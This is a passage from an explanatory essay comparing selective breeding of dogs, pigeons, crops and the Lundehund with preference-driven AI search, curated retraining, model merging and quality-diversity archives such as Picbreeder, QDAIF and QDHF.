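If both fanciers had wanted long beaks, the variance and heterozygosity would have fallen to zero. If one had wanted long beaks and the other short, but they had let their flocks interbreed, most chicks would have inherited a mixture of genes for long and short beaks, and the extremes would have been much harder to reach.

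### Dog skulls

The best measurements of how much variety breeders produced come from dogs. Drake and Klingenberg (2010), in *Large-scale diversification of skull shape in domestic dogs*, compared the skulls of 106 breeds with those of three wild relatives and of species from across the Carnivora, the order that includes cats, bears, weasels and seals. They marked the same anatomical points on each one and compared shapes after removing differences in size.

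The variation in shape among dogs was comparable to that across the entire order, and some dogs had shapes that no wild carnivoran has. The Panda's Thumb's *"Intraspecific macroevolution" within domestic dog breeds* (2010), a blog post about the study, goes further and claims that dogs vary more than the whole order, but the study found this only for the distance between the two most extreme skulls. For example, the heads of some breeds differ more than those of a cat and a walrus, according to Live Science's *Breeding Has Made Dogs' Heads Incredibly Diverse*.

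Companion dogs varied much more in skull shape than other types. Drake and Klingenberg suggest that pets' skulls had to meet fewer practical demands, such as catching prey. This supports the objection to premise 1, because the dogs that people bred most freely for their looks became the most varied. It also fits the bulldog's breathing trouble, because a dog can survive in a home with a shape that would be fatal in the wild.

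Much of the variation is between short skulls and long ones. Wolves and other carnivorans vary in the same way, so breeders seem to have exaggerated existing variation, as the fanciers did with long and short beaks.

Drake told Live Science that selective breeding had produced the diversity of dogs in the last few hundred years, but later evidence puts much of it earlier. Evin, Ameen and colleagues measured 643 skulls of dogs and their wild relatives from the past 50,000 years in *The emergence and diversification of dog morphology*. Skull shapes began to diversify about 8,200 years ago, and Neolithic dogs already had half of today's range, according to *Extensive dog diversity millennia before modern breeding practices*, a summary from the Bavarian state natural history collections (SNSB). No early dog had a face as short as a bulldog's or as long as a borzoi's.

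Breeders have measurably changed some breeds since the first shows. Drake and Klingenberg (2007), in *The pace of morphological change*, found that St Bernard skulls shifted steadily over nearly 120 years towards the features in the breed standard. A shift like this across a whole breed can make it more different from other breeds without making its own members more varied.

Breeders' taste also added little variety to parts they could not see. In *Size Variation under Domestication*, Schweizer, Lebrun and colleagues (2017) studied the inner ears of wolves, dogs and dingoes. The shapes were largely the same, and the inner ears of modern dogs were not significantly more varied than those of prehistoric dogs. Dogs need to hear and keep their balance, so natural selection may also have kept the inner ear stable.

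Cats show that a long history with people is not enough to produce such variety. *Patterns and implications of extensive heterochrony in carnivoran cranial suture closure* notes that people domesticated cats and dogs at roughly similar times, but that dog breeds vary far more in form. Biologists have long suspected that the way a dog's skull grows makes its shape easier to change. People also bred dogs for many more jobs.

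### How Picbreeder worked

Picbreeder, the website where visitors bred images, is the closest AI counterpart to the pigeon clubs. It ran from 2008 until about 2016. A small neural network drew each image by calculating each point's brightness and colour from its position and its distance from the centre. The network was the genotype and the image was the phenotype. Mutation altered the network's connections or added new ones.

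A visitor could start from random images or from any published picture, which was called branching. The visitor bred for as many generations as they liked and published the result. The original picture stayed on the website, so a branch never replaced its parent. A surviving dataset contains 9,758 published images and their ancestry.

When one visitor tired of a lineage, another could continue it. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* traces one lineage from a face to an eye, then to a frog and finally to a car.

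In 2011, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley took images that people had bred on Picbreeder, set them as fixed targets, and tried to evolve the same kind of network to reproduce them. The attempts mostly failed. A likely reason is that the useful intermediate steps don't resemble the target. A program selecting for resemblance to a car would discard a picture of a frog, even if a car could have evolved from it.

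This failure applies to evolution towards a fixed target, not to every way of copying a picture. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* reports that later researchers did better by adding a search for variety, and that gradient descent on a network with a fixed structure works well. The failure also doesn't show that taste always widens a search, because a visitor who insisted on cars from the start might have failed in the same way.

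How a picture was made can also affect which variations can be made from it. People bred a picture of a skull, and changing one connection in the network that generated it could open the mouth or make an eye wink. When gradient descent trained a network to copy the skull, similar changes distorted the picture much more chaotically. A visitor who branched from the bred skull could therefore expect more usable variations than one who branched from the copy.

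### A model in place of Picbreeder's visitors

The human archive records only one run of Picbreeder, so it can't show which of the site's features mattered. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* therefore describes a repeatable version in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chooses the images.

At the start of each session, the model saw a sample of 100 published images, with equal numbers of top-rated, best-rated recent, most-branched, newest and randomly chosen ones. It then branched from one of these or started afresh, bred images for twenty generations, and published one result. Separate copies of the model rated the published images. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and the researchers ran every setting six times with different random seeds.

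They scored each archive in four ways. Recognisability measures how closely its best images match the names of 1,824 common objects. Visual coverage measures how widely the images vary in appearance, and semantic coverage measures how widely their one-sentence captions vary in meaning. Tree balance is low when a few favourites have most of the descendants. Higher scores are better for the first three.

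| Who made the choices | Recognisability | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, no added randomness | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model, 25% random choices | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Model with 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Chance alone | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
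| Picbreeder's human visitors | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

Without added randomness, the archives filled with dozens of near-copies of a few forms, such as foxes and fishbones. Their coverage was no better than chance, since the differences were about the size of the statistical error. The model's taste made the images more recognisable but did not make the archives more varied.

The model also kept branching from the same favourites, much as dog owners all want puppies from the same champion. When the researchers replaced a quarter of its choices within sessions with random ones, coverage increased and the images looked more varied. But tree balance hardly changed, and most images still descended from the same few ancestors.

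Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did worse and kept producing mushrooms. More memory did not reliably help either. A model that could see only the current screen often published duplicates, and one that could also see ten earlier steps produced many soda cans. When the researchers let the model see its whole session and also told it to explain what was new about its image, semantic coverage returned to the level in the first row. The instruction may have helped more than the extra memory.

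The largest improvement came from varying the taste. The researchers had another model write 1,000 short personality descriptions, and each session used one at random. When only ten were used, each personality had about 200 sessions and could keep returning to its own earlier work. One told to search for the dry red of terracotta published a large set of nearly identical red swatches.

With 1,000 personalities, each had about two sessions, so a personality would rarely find its own work in the sample and usually had to start from something bred to another's taste. Visual coverage rose from 0.614 to 0.665, an increase many times larger than the statistical error, and the family trees became much more balanced.

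A drawback was that between 10% and 20% of the images were dense grey patterns with no recognisable subject. These probably inflate semantic coverage, because a caption for a meaningless pattern could describe almost anything. The 1,000 personalities scored slightly above the human visitors on that measure, but the lead is smaller than the statistical error and may be partly due to these patterns.

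The experiment can't show why the human archive was better on most measures, because the researchers ran no new trial with people. Picbreeder's visitors could browse the whole site, read titles, stop whenever they liked and come back years later. The model could do none of this, and any of these differences, or a difference in taste, might explain the gap. The researchers also chose their measures to capture what they already admired in the human archive. They suggest asking people to judge the archives or to use the system under controlled conditions.

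The comparison between one personality and 1,000 is more reliable because the software, model and number of sessions were the same. But the personalities were all instructions to a single model, and 1,000 real people might differ in ways that no instruction captures.

### Opposed tastes in one model

Picbreeder kept different tastes in separate branches. In curated retraining, everyone's choices go into the same model, so it is less clear that a minority taste can survive.

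Suppose 60% of people always pick a bright picture if they see one, and 40% always pick a dark one. If they see two pictures at a time, the dark kind gradually disappears, as in the earlier example where it fell to 11% after ten rounds. Showing more pictures changes the outcome:

| Pictures shown at a time | Share of dark pictures in the long run |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 32% |
| Very many | 40% |

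When dark pictures are rare, the chance that a set of K pictures contains one is about K times their share of the output. If a set contains one, the person choosing wants it 40% of the time. Each round therefore multiplies the share of dark pictures by about 0.4 × K, which is 0.8 for two pictures and 1.2 for three. A minority's favourites survive only if K times the minority's share of the choosers is greater than one.

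*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, by Falahati and colleagues, proves a more general result for very large K. In each round, one taste decides a share q of the choices, and the other decides the rest. The model keeps producing both kinds of output under these conditions:

- No output is close to ideal for both tastes.
- The first model already produces some of each kind.
- Outputs that are close to ideal for neither taste lose ground in every round.
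- Each group likes its own kind much more than the other kind, and neither group is too small.

The last condition is harder to meet when tastes are weak, so mild disagreement protects variety much less than strong disagreement does. If both groups have equally strong tastes and there are only two kinds of picture, the equation requires the minority's share of the choosers to exceed the chance that one of its members, shown one picture of each kind, would pick the kind they usually reject. A minority of more than 10% is enough if people choose their favourite kind 90% of the time, but it must exceed 40% if they choose it only 60% of the time.

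Falahati and colleagues tested this on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with each taste favouring a single class. They reported variety as entropy, which can be converted into the number of equally common classes that would give the same entropy.

| Tastes | Equivalent number of equally common classes |
|---|---|
| One | 1.0 |
| Two, split 90/10 | 1.0 |
| Two, split 80/20 | 1.1 |
| Two, split 70/30 | 1.0 |
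| Two, split 60/40 | 2.2 |
| Two, split 50/50 | 3.0 |
| Three, equal | 3.9 |
| Four, equal | 5.3 |
| Five, equal | 5.4 |

In theory, very strong tastes would have produced a 70/30 mixture, but a 30% minority had practically no effect. Two equal tastes gave the equivalent of three classes, so some images that neither taste favoured must have remained. The theory describes the long run, which these models may not have reached.

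Tastes also have to be far enough apart. In a simpler experiment with points on a plane, Falahati and colleagues moved the two ideals closer together. Below a certain distance, the model produced a compromise between the ideals instead of two clusters. They then retrained GPT-2, an early language model, for two preferred text lengths. Its output lengths stayed more varied when the targets were further apart. Darwin's fanciers fit this theory because they disliked anything in the middle.

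According to the theory, even when both kinds survive, each group selects its own favourites more and more narrowly, as pigeon breeders do within a loft. The CIFAR-10 results were more encouraging, because images within a class were also much more varied with two equal tastes than with one.

### Tastes that follow what people see

People's tastes can also change in response to the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, by Wei and colleagues, assumes that people gradually come to like whatever the model shows them most. In each round, their taste moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the average features of the model's output.

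Suppose people start with no preference between familiar and unfamiliar pictures, but 55% of the pictures the model produces happen to be familiar. Let s be the strength of their preference for familiar pictures, starting at zero. When people choose from very many pictures, each round multiplies the odds of a familiar picture by eˢ. Then s moves a tenth of the way towards the familiar share minus the unfamiliar share. After ten rounds, 67% of the output is familiar, and after twenty, 97% is. If the model had started at 45%, unfamiliar pictures would have taken over in the same way.

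Wei and colleagues prove that if a model trains only on people's choices, whichever kind starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and people's taste will take over completely, however many kinds there are.

Their main experiment is less persuasive. When people started out preferring airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of the images to more than 95% in twenty rounds, and cats took over in another run where people started out preferring cats. But taste moved only 1% of the way towards the output in each round, so a fixed preference for the same class would have given much the same result. The lock-in also depended on training only on chosen images. When real photographs made up 90% of each batch, the classes stayed nearly equal.

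Selection is also harder to tell from drift when people's tastes follow the output. With a fixed taste, repeated runs tend to lose variety in the same direction. If taste follows the output, a chance early lead can send one run towards airplanes and another towards cats, which looks like drift even though people's choices caused most of the change.

If people became bored with whatever they saw most, the effect would reverse. In the same example, taste would move away from the more common kind, and the mix would swing back and forth before settling at half and half. Variety therefore depends in part on whether users of a particular system grow attached to its style or tired of it.

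### Models that train on one another's choices

Suppose one company's users always choose bright pictures from a large selection, and another's always choose dark ones. If each company retrains its model only on its own users' choices, one model ends up producing only bright pictures and the other only dark ones. As with the two flocks of pigeons, H is zero within each model and 0.5 across the two. This example assumes that the companies keep their training data separate, but developers often train one company's model on text or images that people selected from another's output.

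If each company takes half its training data from the other's users, both models will produce half bright and half dark pictures. H rises to 0.5 within each model and stays at 0.5 across the two, so the difference between them disappears. A breeder who crossed the long-beaked flock with the short-beaked one would also replace variation between flocks with variation within them.

Each company's customers get more variety but less of what they asked for, since half the pictures now suit the other company's users. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied how well two interacting models satisfy their own users. When a model trains on its own output, more human selection improves the match with its users' preferences. With two models, one group's choices also affect the other model, whose output then feeds back into the first. They show that this can weaken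 the improvement or reverse it, so that more selection leaves users less satisfied. They also prove that the two models settle into a stable state if each trains on enough real data. They measured satisfaction, so the result does not establish whether variety rises or falls.

### Which arrangements of taste widen a search

Taste narrows a search when everyone choosing wants the same thing, or when people come to want whatever the search produces most. It can widen a search when people disagree strongly, have enough candidates to find what they like, and can build on one another's work without replacing it. Premise 1 therefore holds for a single lineage under one steady taste. Having many people choose doesn't guarantee variety.

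Preference tuning usually combines all the ratings into one reward model, so strong disagreement among raters can have the same effect as a slight preference they all share. To preserve this disagreement, developers would have to record which rater made each choice and select for each taste separately.

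## What can be recovered after variety is lost

Premise 4 of the breeder's warning is that variety, once lost, is hard to recover. Any unrelated animals can help make a population varied again, but a breeder can recover a particular variant only if some living or stored stock still carries it. The Lundehund, a small Norwegian dog breed, included black and white dogs before the Second World War, but these have since died out. Another breed could supply new coat colours, but not whatever other variants those dogs carried.

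### Seed banks and wild relatives

Seed banks keep variants that farmers no longer grow. Staff dry the seeds and freeze them, usually at about −18°C, and many kinds survive for decades.

Frozen seeds still die eventually, so staff test samples for germination and grow new plants to replace ageing stock. Each regrowing is a small genetic bottleneck. If staff grow fifty plants of a cross-pollinating variety, the new seed keeps about 99% of the old heterozygosity (H), but a variant that made up 1% of the gene copies has a 37% chance of disappearing. Some seeds, such as those of cocoa and mango, don't survive drying, so collections have to keep these crops as living plants or tissue.

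A seed bank also can't return what nobody collected. The gaps are largest for the wild relatives of crops. *Back into the wild* (Zhang, Mittal and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that more than 70% of these species urgently need collecting. For more than 95%, existing collections don't cover the full range of places and conditions in which the plants grow, so a bank may hold a species but lack the one population that resists a new disease.

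Breeders have taken many resistance genes from crops' wild relatives. Zhang and colleagues list genes that protect rice against blast and bacterial blight, wheat against stem rust and powdery mildew, and soybean against nematodes. Wild plants can even supply variants that early farmers never brought into their fields.

Breeders can usually cross a crop with its closest wild relatives and get fertile offspring. Crosses with more distant relatives often fail, though some have succeeded. After a successful cross, breeders must breed the offspring back to the crop for several generations to remove unwanted wild DNA. Farming and climate change also threaten many of the wild populations.

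Recovery from the 1970 corn blight was quick because seed companies still had lines with ordinary cytoplasm. Nobody had to find a resistance gene in a wild grass and spend years breeding it into maize. A stored variant is much more useful in an emergency if it is already in a plant that farmers can grow.

### The Lundehund cross

Norwegians once used Lundehunds to fetch live puffins from burrows on steep cliffs. The dogs have extra toes, unusually flexible joints and ears that fold shut. The breed declined after people began catching puffins with nets in the 1850s, and bottlenecks in the 1940s and 1960s each left only about five dogs.

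In *Cross-Breeding Is Inevitable to Conserve the Highly Inbred Population of Puffin Hunter* (2017), Kettunen, Daverdin and colleagues traced 76% of the genes in puppies born in early 2015 to two ancestors. They estimated the effective population size at 13, although about 1,200 dogs were alive. Breeders report small litters and poor fertility, and an intestinal disease causes about 30% of deaths.

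In 2014 the Norwegian Kennel Club began crossing Lundehunds with three similar Nordic breeds, starting with the Norwegian Buhund. *Genetic Rescue of the Highly Inbred Norwegian Lundehund* (Melis, Pertoldi and colleagues, 2022) compared DNA from 41 dogs at about 8,000 positions known to vary among dogs. The first-generation dogs had one Lundehund and one Buhund parent, and were bred back to Lundehunds to produce the second generation.

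| Dogs | Positions at which the average dog has two different variants | H within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Lundehund | 4.3% | 0.04 |
| Buhund | 26.9% | 0.27 |
| First cross | 27.2% | 0.20 |
| Bred back to Lundehunds | 15.3% | 0.13 |

The first cross raised the variation within each dog more than sixfold. A first-generation dog gets one set of chromosomes from each breed, so it has two different variants wherever the two sets differ. The dogs resemble one another in this respect, so H for the group is lower than for Buhunds.

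Breeding back to Lundehunds then removed just over half of the gain, close to the expected half. A second-generation dog has a one-in-two chance of inheriting the Buhund copy of each gene, so the expected figure is halfway between 27.2% and 4.3%, or 15.8%. Each further backcross would halve the remaining gain, so after five backcrosses the figure would be about 5%.

The benefit of the Dalmatian cross could last through five backcrosses because breeders needed only one gene and could test for its effect. Nobody knows which genes cause the Lundehund's intestinal disease, so its breeders need variation across the whole genome. Melis and colleagues suggest mating crossbred dogs from the different lines with one another before breeding them back to Lundehunds again.

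Early health results are encouraging. Nine second-generation litters averaged 4.2 puppies, compared with 3 for Lundehunds. None of the crossbred dogs had shown signs of the intestinal disease, but the oldest second-generation dogs were only five. The crossbreds kept the Lundehund's extra toes, folding ears and flexible joints, but varied more in size and build.

The rescue has its own bottleneck because it depends on very few outside dogs. According to DogWellNet's *Working for breed health activities of the Norwegian Lundehund Club*, breeders had used three Buhunds, two Icelandic sheepdogs and one Norrbottenspets. Breeders' preferences for appearance may also remove some of the new variation. DogWellNet's *The Norwegian Lundehund Outcross Project* describes the original plan, under which breeders would choose second-generation dogs partly for their conformation, or build, although genetic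 tests could check that this did not remove too much variety. Melis and colleagues report that breeders were still selecting only on health and behaviour at the time of their study.

In a newer British scheme, the Kennel Club keeps a separate register for crosses between Leonbergers, a very large breed, and other dogs. Before a crossbred dog can move to the main register, it needs clear health results and an assessment by two championship judges.

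### Optimum contribution selection

Breeders can also slow the loss of variety while continuing to select. Optimum contribution selection sets how many offspring each parent should have, so that the next generation scores as high as possible on the wanted traits without exceeding a limit on average relatedness.

Suppose four unrelated rams, none of them inbred, score 10, 8, 6 and 4 for fleece, and all the ewes are equally good. We can then measure the lambs' relatedness as the chance that two drawn at random have the same father.

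| Share of lambs from each ram | Average score of the rams used | Chance of the same father |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 10 | 100% |
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 9 | 50% |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 8 | 30% |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 7 | 25% |

If the shepherd sets the limit at 30%, the third row gives the highest possible score. Compared with using all four rams equally, it gives a third of the available improvement in score but raises the chance of a shared father by only five percentage points.

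This method protects variety that a population still has, but can't create more. When Kettunen and colleagues applied it to purebred Lundehunds, inbreeding in the next generation stayed at 38% no matter how they limited the use of each male. Breeders had already tried to avoid mating close relatives, but this made no difference because all available mates were almost equally closely related. The average relatedness between males and females was 0.78, on a scale where full siblings from unrelated parents score 0.5.

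Allowing six crossbred dogs to take part changed the result. If each male could father up to ten litters, the best plan reduced inbreeding in the next generation to 21%. But it used only two males, both crossbred, to father all twenty litters, which could cause trouble when the puppies bred. Minimising inbreeding for only one generation can therefore recreate the popular-sire problem.

The number of outside dogs mattered more than the number of breeds they came from. Adding ten outside dogs to a breeding group of thirty Lundehunds cut average relatedness by about 40%. Much of this drop is arithmetic, because two parents drawn from the mixed group are both Lundehunds only 56% of the time (0.75²).

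Developers could similarly limit how much of a model's next training set comes from near-identical outputs. As with the Lundehunds, this would help only while the model still produced alternatives.

### How much fresh data a model needs

Fresh real data can do for a retrained model what outside dogs did for the Lundehund. Gilestro compares it to immigration and calculates how much a model needs to withstand drift. Suppose each round of training uses n examples from the previous model and m examples of real data. If m is much smaller than n, diversity eventually settles at

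H ≈ H* × 2m ÷ (2m + 1)

where H* is the diversity of the real data. What matters is the number of real examples, not their share of the training set. One per round keeps two-thirds of the diversity, and ten keep 95%, whether the other examples number two hundred or two million.

Tracing two training examples back through the earlier examples they came from shows why n drops out. In each round, the chance that both came from the same example, which makes them identical, is about 1/n. The chance that one of them came from the real data is about 2m/n. The second event is therefore 2m times as likely in any round, and it happens first with probability 2m ÷ (2m + 1). A larger training set makes both events rarer by the same factor.

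H can stay high even when rare kinds are lost. A kind with frequency p in the real data appears among m real examples with a probability of about 1 − e^(−mp). When m = 1/p, this probability is 63%. The table shows the figures for a kind that makes up one in 10,000 real examples, assuming n is much larger than m.

| Real examples per round | Diversity kept | Chance that the rare kind appears among them |
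|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 1% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 30,000 | More than 99.9% | 95% |

How much real data developers need therefore depends on the rarest kind they want to keep. Even a kind that appears in one round may be lost in the next, because the model learns from a new sample. Choosing the data carefully can help. In a simulation with ten topics, Gilestro compared giving all the real examples to one topic with spreading the same number across all ten. The topic that got them all kept about half of its rare items, but spreading them out preserved only 7%.

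Trained networks may need more real data than the simple model suggests. A digit-drawing network that made common kinds of digit even more common still kept all thirty kinds when real drawings made up about 10% of the data. In the simple model, 5% was enough to keep 95% of diversity, though that is a less demanding standard than keeping every kind.

The rule predicts the level of diversity a model eventually reaches, not how quickly a collapsed model recovers. If ten of the 200 training examples in each round are real, real data replaces half of the old mix in about fourteen rounds. If ten of two million are real, this takes about 140,000 rounds. Drift is just as slow in a set that large, so ten real examples per round can preserve a model's existing variety, but they restore lost variety too slowly to be useful.

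Another limitation, more important for preference-driven search, is that the rule covers only drift. When people's preferences remove variety, the share of real data does matter. In the earlier example, where familiar pictures win 60% of pairings, suppose developers add ten real pictures per round, half of them unfamiliar. If the other 190 training pictures are people's picks, unfamiliar pictures settle at about 11% of the training set, ignoring drift. If there are a million picks, unfamiliar pictures fall to about one in 40,000. Selection removes a fixed proportion of the unfamiliar pictures each round, so a larger set of picks needs more real pictures to balance the loss.

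Developers also need to know which data are real. In another of Gilestro's simulations, a population's own collapsed output became the new standard for real data. The population never recovered the missing items, whatever real data he supplied afterwards. A company could make the same mistake if it treated text from its old models as a record of how people write.

### Merging models with relatives and ancestors

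Developers can sometimes recover a lost ability from another model by merging the two, usually by averaging their parameters. Gilestro started two small image classifiers from the same trained network, then trained each on classes the other lacked. Each forgot the other's classes and scored about 50% on the full set. A model with their averaged parameters scored 95.5%, so it recovered nearly everything either had lost.

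This worked because the two models' skills did not conflict. When he trained pairs of models to give contradictory labels to the same images, the merged model's accuracy fell from 97% to 3% as the share of contradictory classes grew. The merged model can't give both answers to the same question, whereas a dog can carry different alleles from each parent.

It is often safer to merge a model with an older version of itself than with a model from another lineage, because the two versions are more alike. Gilestro tested this with three lineages of a small language model that learned six skills over six generations. Final accuracy was 0.27 when each lineage always merged with a contemporary from another lineage, and 0.66 when each merged with its own ancestor from three generations earlier. Merging with the ancestor worked better in all three repetitions.

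But lineages that never merged did even better, with an accuracy of 0.80. They had practised their old skills in every generation and largely kept them, so an ancestor had little to restore. The result is good evidence about which partner does less harm, but weak evidence that merging with an ancestor recovers lost variety. Testing that would require a lineage that had forgotten a skill its ancestor still had.

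### Exact copies and variation on demand

Saved models are easier to preserve than seeds. Seeds have to be regrown every few decades, which can cause genetic drift, while a model file can be copied exactly without retraining the model. Storage is also cheap. A model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a hundred versions would fit on an ordinary two-terabyte disk.

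If a company finds that preference tuning has narrowed a model's range of styles, it can return to the untuned version. This loses whatever else the tuning improved, so the company can instead use the old model to generate examples of the missing styles and add them to the new model's training data. Dog breeders can do something similar with frozen semen, but they must breed a new generation to get any benefit.

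The company must have saved the old version, though, and outsiders may not have access to it. An earlier version also can't provide what it never learned, such as a particular style of painting.

AI developers can also ask for new variation, whereas breeders have to wait for mutation. In mammals, a given DNA position mutates in roughly one in 100 million copies each generation. A breed of 1,500 dogs has 3,000 copies of each position, so breeders would wait an average of about 33,000 generations for a mutation at the position they needed. But someone who notices that a language model never writes limericks can ask for one and get an answer in seconds.

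Prompting for a style works only if the model can still produce it. The image model FLUX lost stylistic range after preference tuning, even when prompts named the style. If such a model still has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing the right picture, 30,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. A computer can make that many pictures, but a person or program must be able to recognise the right one. If the chance has fallen to one in ten billion, the style is lost for practical purposes.

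Someone also has to notice what is missing. A user can ask for a limerick because she knows that limericks exist, but she can't ask for a kind of poem that nobody has thought of. This is a serious limitation for open-ended search, which is supposed to find things its users could not have requested.

### Archives that keep the best of each kind

An archive reduces the need for recovery by keeping different kinds of candidate throughout the search. A common method, called MAP-Elites, divides the possibilities into a grid with one cell for each kind. It then repeats four steps:

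1. Pick a stored candidate at random.
2. Make a changed version of it.
3. Measure the new candidate's quality and find which cell it belongs in.
4. Store it if that cell is empty or if it is better than the candidate already there.

Quality-diversity search looks for good candidates of many kinds by selecting within each kind, much as pigeon fanciers selected within their breeds. A limerick therefore competes only with other limericks, even if users prefer sonnets.

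In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) describe QDAIF, a system in which language models write new texts based on stored ones, rate their quality and assign each to a cell in a grid. For poetry, GPT-4 did all three tasks, and each of the 25 cells combined one of five genres with one of five tones. The total score was the sum of the best quality rating in each cell, so a perfect poem in every cell would score 250. After 200 poems, QDAIF scored 130, compared with 76 for requesting 200 poems without guidance and 99 for repeatedly rewriting one starting poem.

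QDAIF still left some cells empty, including cells for limericks. Coverage improved when each request named a randomly chosen genre and tone. But asking for a new poem of a random genre and tone, without building on earlier poems, scored about as well. When people already know which kinds they want, most of the benefit may come from asking for each kind.

QDAIF also did less impressively in people's ratings of stories and opinion pieces than in the automatic scores. On a measure combining quality and variety, it scored 0.772, while a fixed prompt with three handwritten examples scored 0.767. Keeping different kinds of text did help compared with a search that selected for quality alone, which scored 0.650. The raters were the researchers and some of their colleagues, though they did not know which method had produced each text.

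The archive can also fill with texts that the judging model overrated. The model's ratings mostly agreed with people's, but agreed less on the texts it rated highest. Bradley and colleagues suspect that some texts had features that earned high ratings even though the texts weren't good. Since each cell keeps only its highest-rated text, such a text could permanently displace a better one.

The grid also protects only the differences it measures. If it sorts stories by genre and ending, a first-person story can replace a third-person one, and nothing in the archive will show that a point of view has disappeared. When the grid sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories neglected how the two characters interacted.

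### Learning which differences matter

A system can learn from people how candidates differ, without anyone naming the differences in advance. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, QDHF, in which a judge sees three candidates and says which of the last two is more like the first. From many such judgements, the system learns to place similar candidates close together. It uses these positions as the grid for its archive and asks for more judgements as the search finds new candidates.

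QDHF was first tested on tasks where the correct measure of difference was known. In one, a simulated robot had to reach as many parts of a maze as possible. The computer judged similarity itself, based on the robot's true position.

| | Share of the maze reached at any time | Share still covered by the final archive |
|---|---|---|
| Grid based on true position | 53% | 53% |
| Grid learned by QDHF | 51% | 27% |

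QDHF explored almost as much of the maze as a search that used the true positions, but its final archive covered only about half of what it had found, probably because the learned grid sometimes put robots that reached different places in the same cell, which could keep only one. In a similar test with a robot arm, coverage fell from 77% to 60%, while methods that learned a grid without similarity judgements ended with archives that covered only about 20%.

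A simple remedy is to store every candidate and use the grid only to decide which ones to build on. This is practical for small files such as poems, but someone still has to find the useful candidates later.

Ding and colleagues also used QDHF to search for varied pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, without retraining it. For prompts about a single subject, raters found the QDHF pictures more diverse in 67% of comparisons and the ordinary ones more diverse in 25%. They preferred the QDHF set 58% of the time and the ordinary set 32%. The generator could evidently produce more variety than it usually did.

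Variety was also higher on the automatic measure, but this is weaker evidence because the same model, DreamSim, both guided the search and measured the result. DreamSim was trained on people's similarity judgements. If it missed a difference, the search would not work to preserve that difference, and the measurement could not show its loss. The human raters provided a more independent check, though they could miss the same things.

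A similarity judgement is less restrictive than a preference, because someone who dislikes dark pictures can still say that they differ from bright ones. But people's interests affect which differences they notice. If judges compare dogs by coat and ear shape, an archive built from their answers could hold every combination of the two without ever keeping a dog for breathing more easily.
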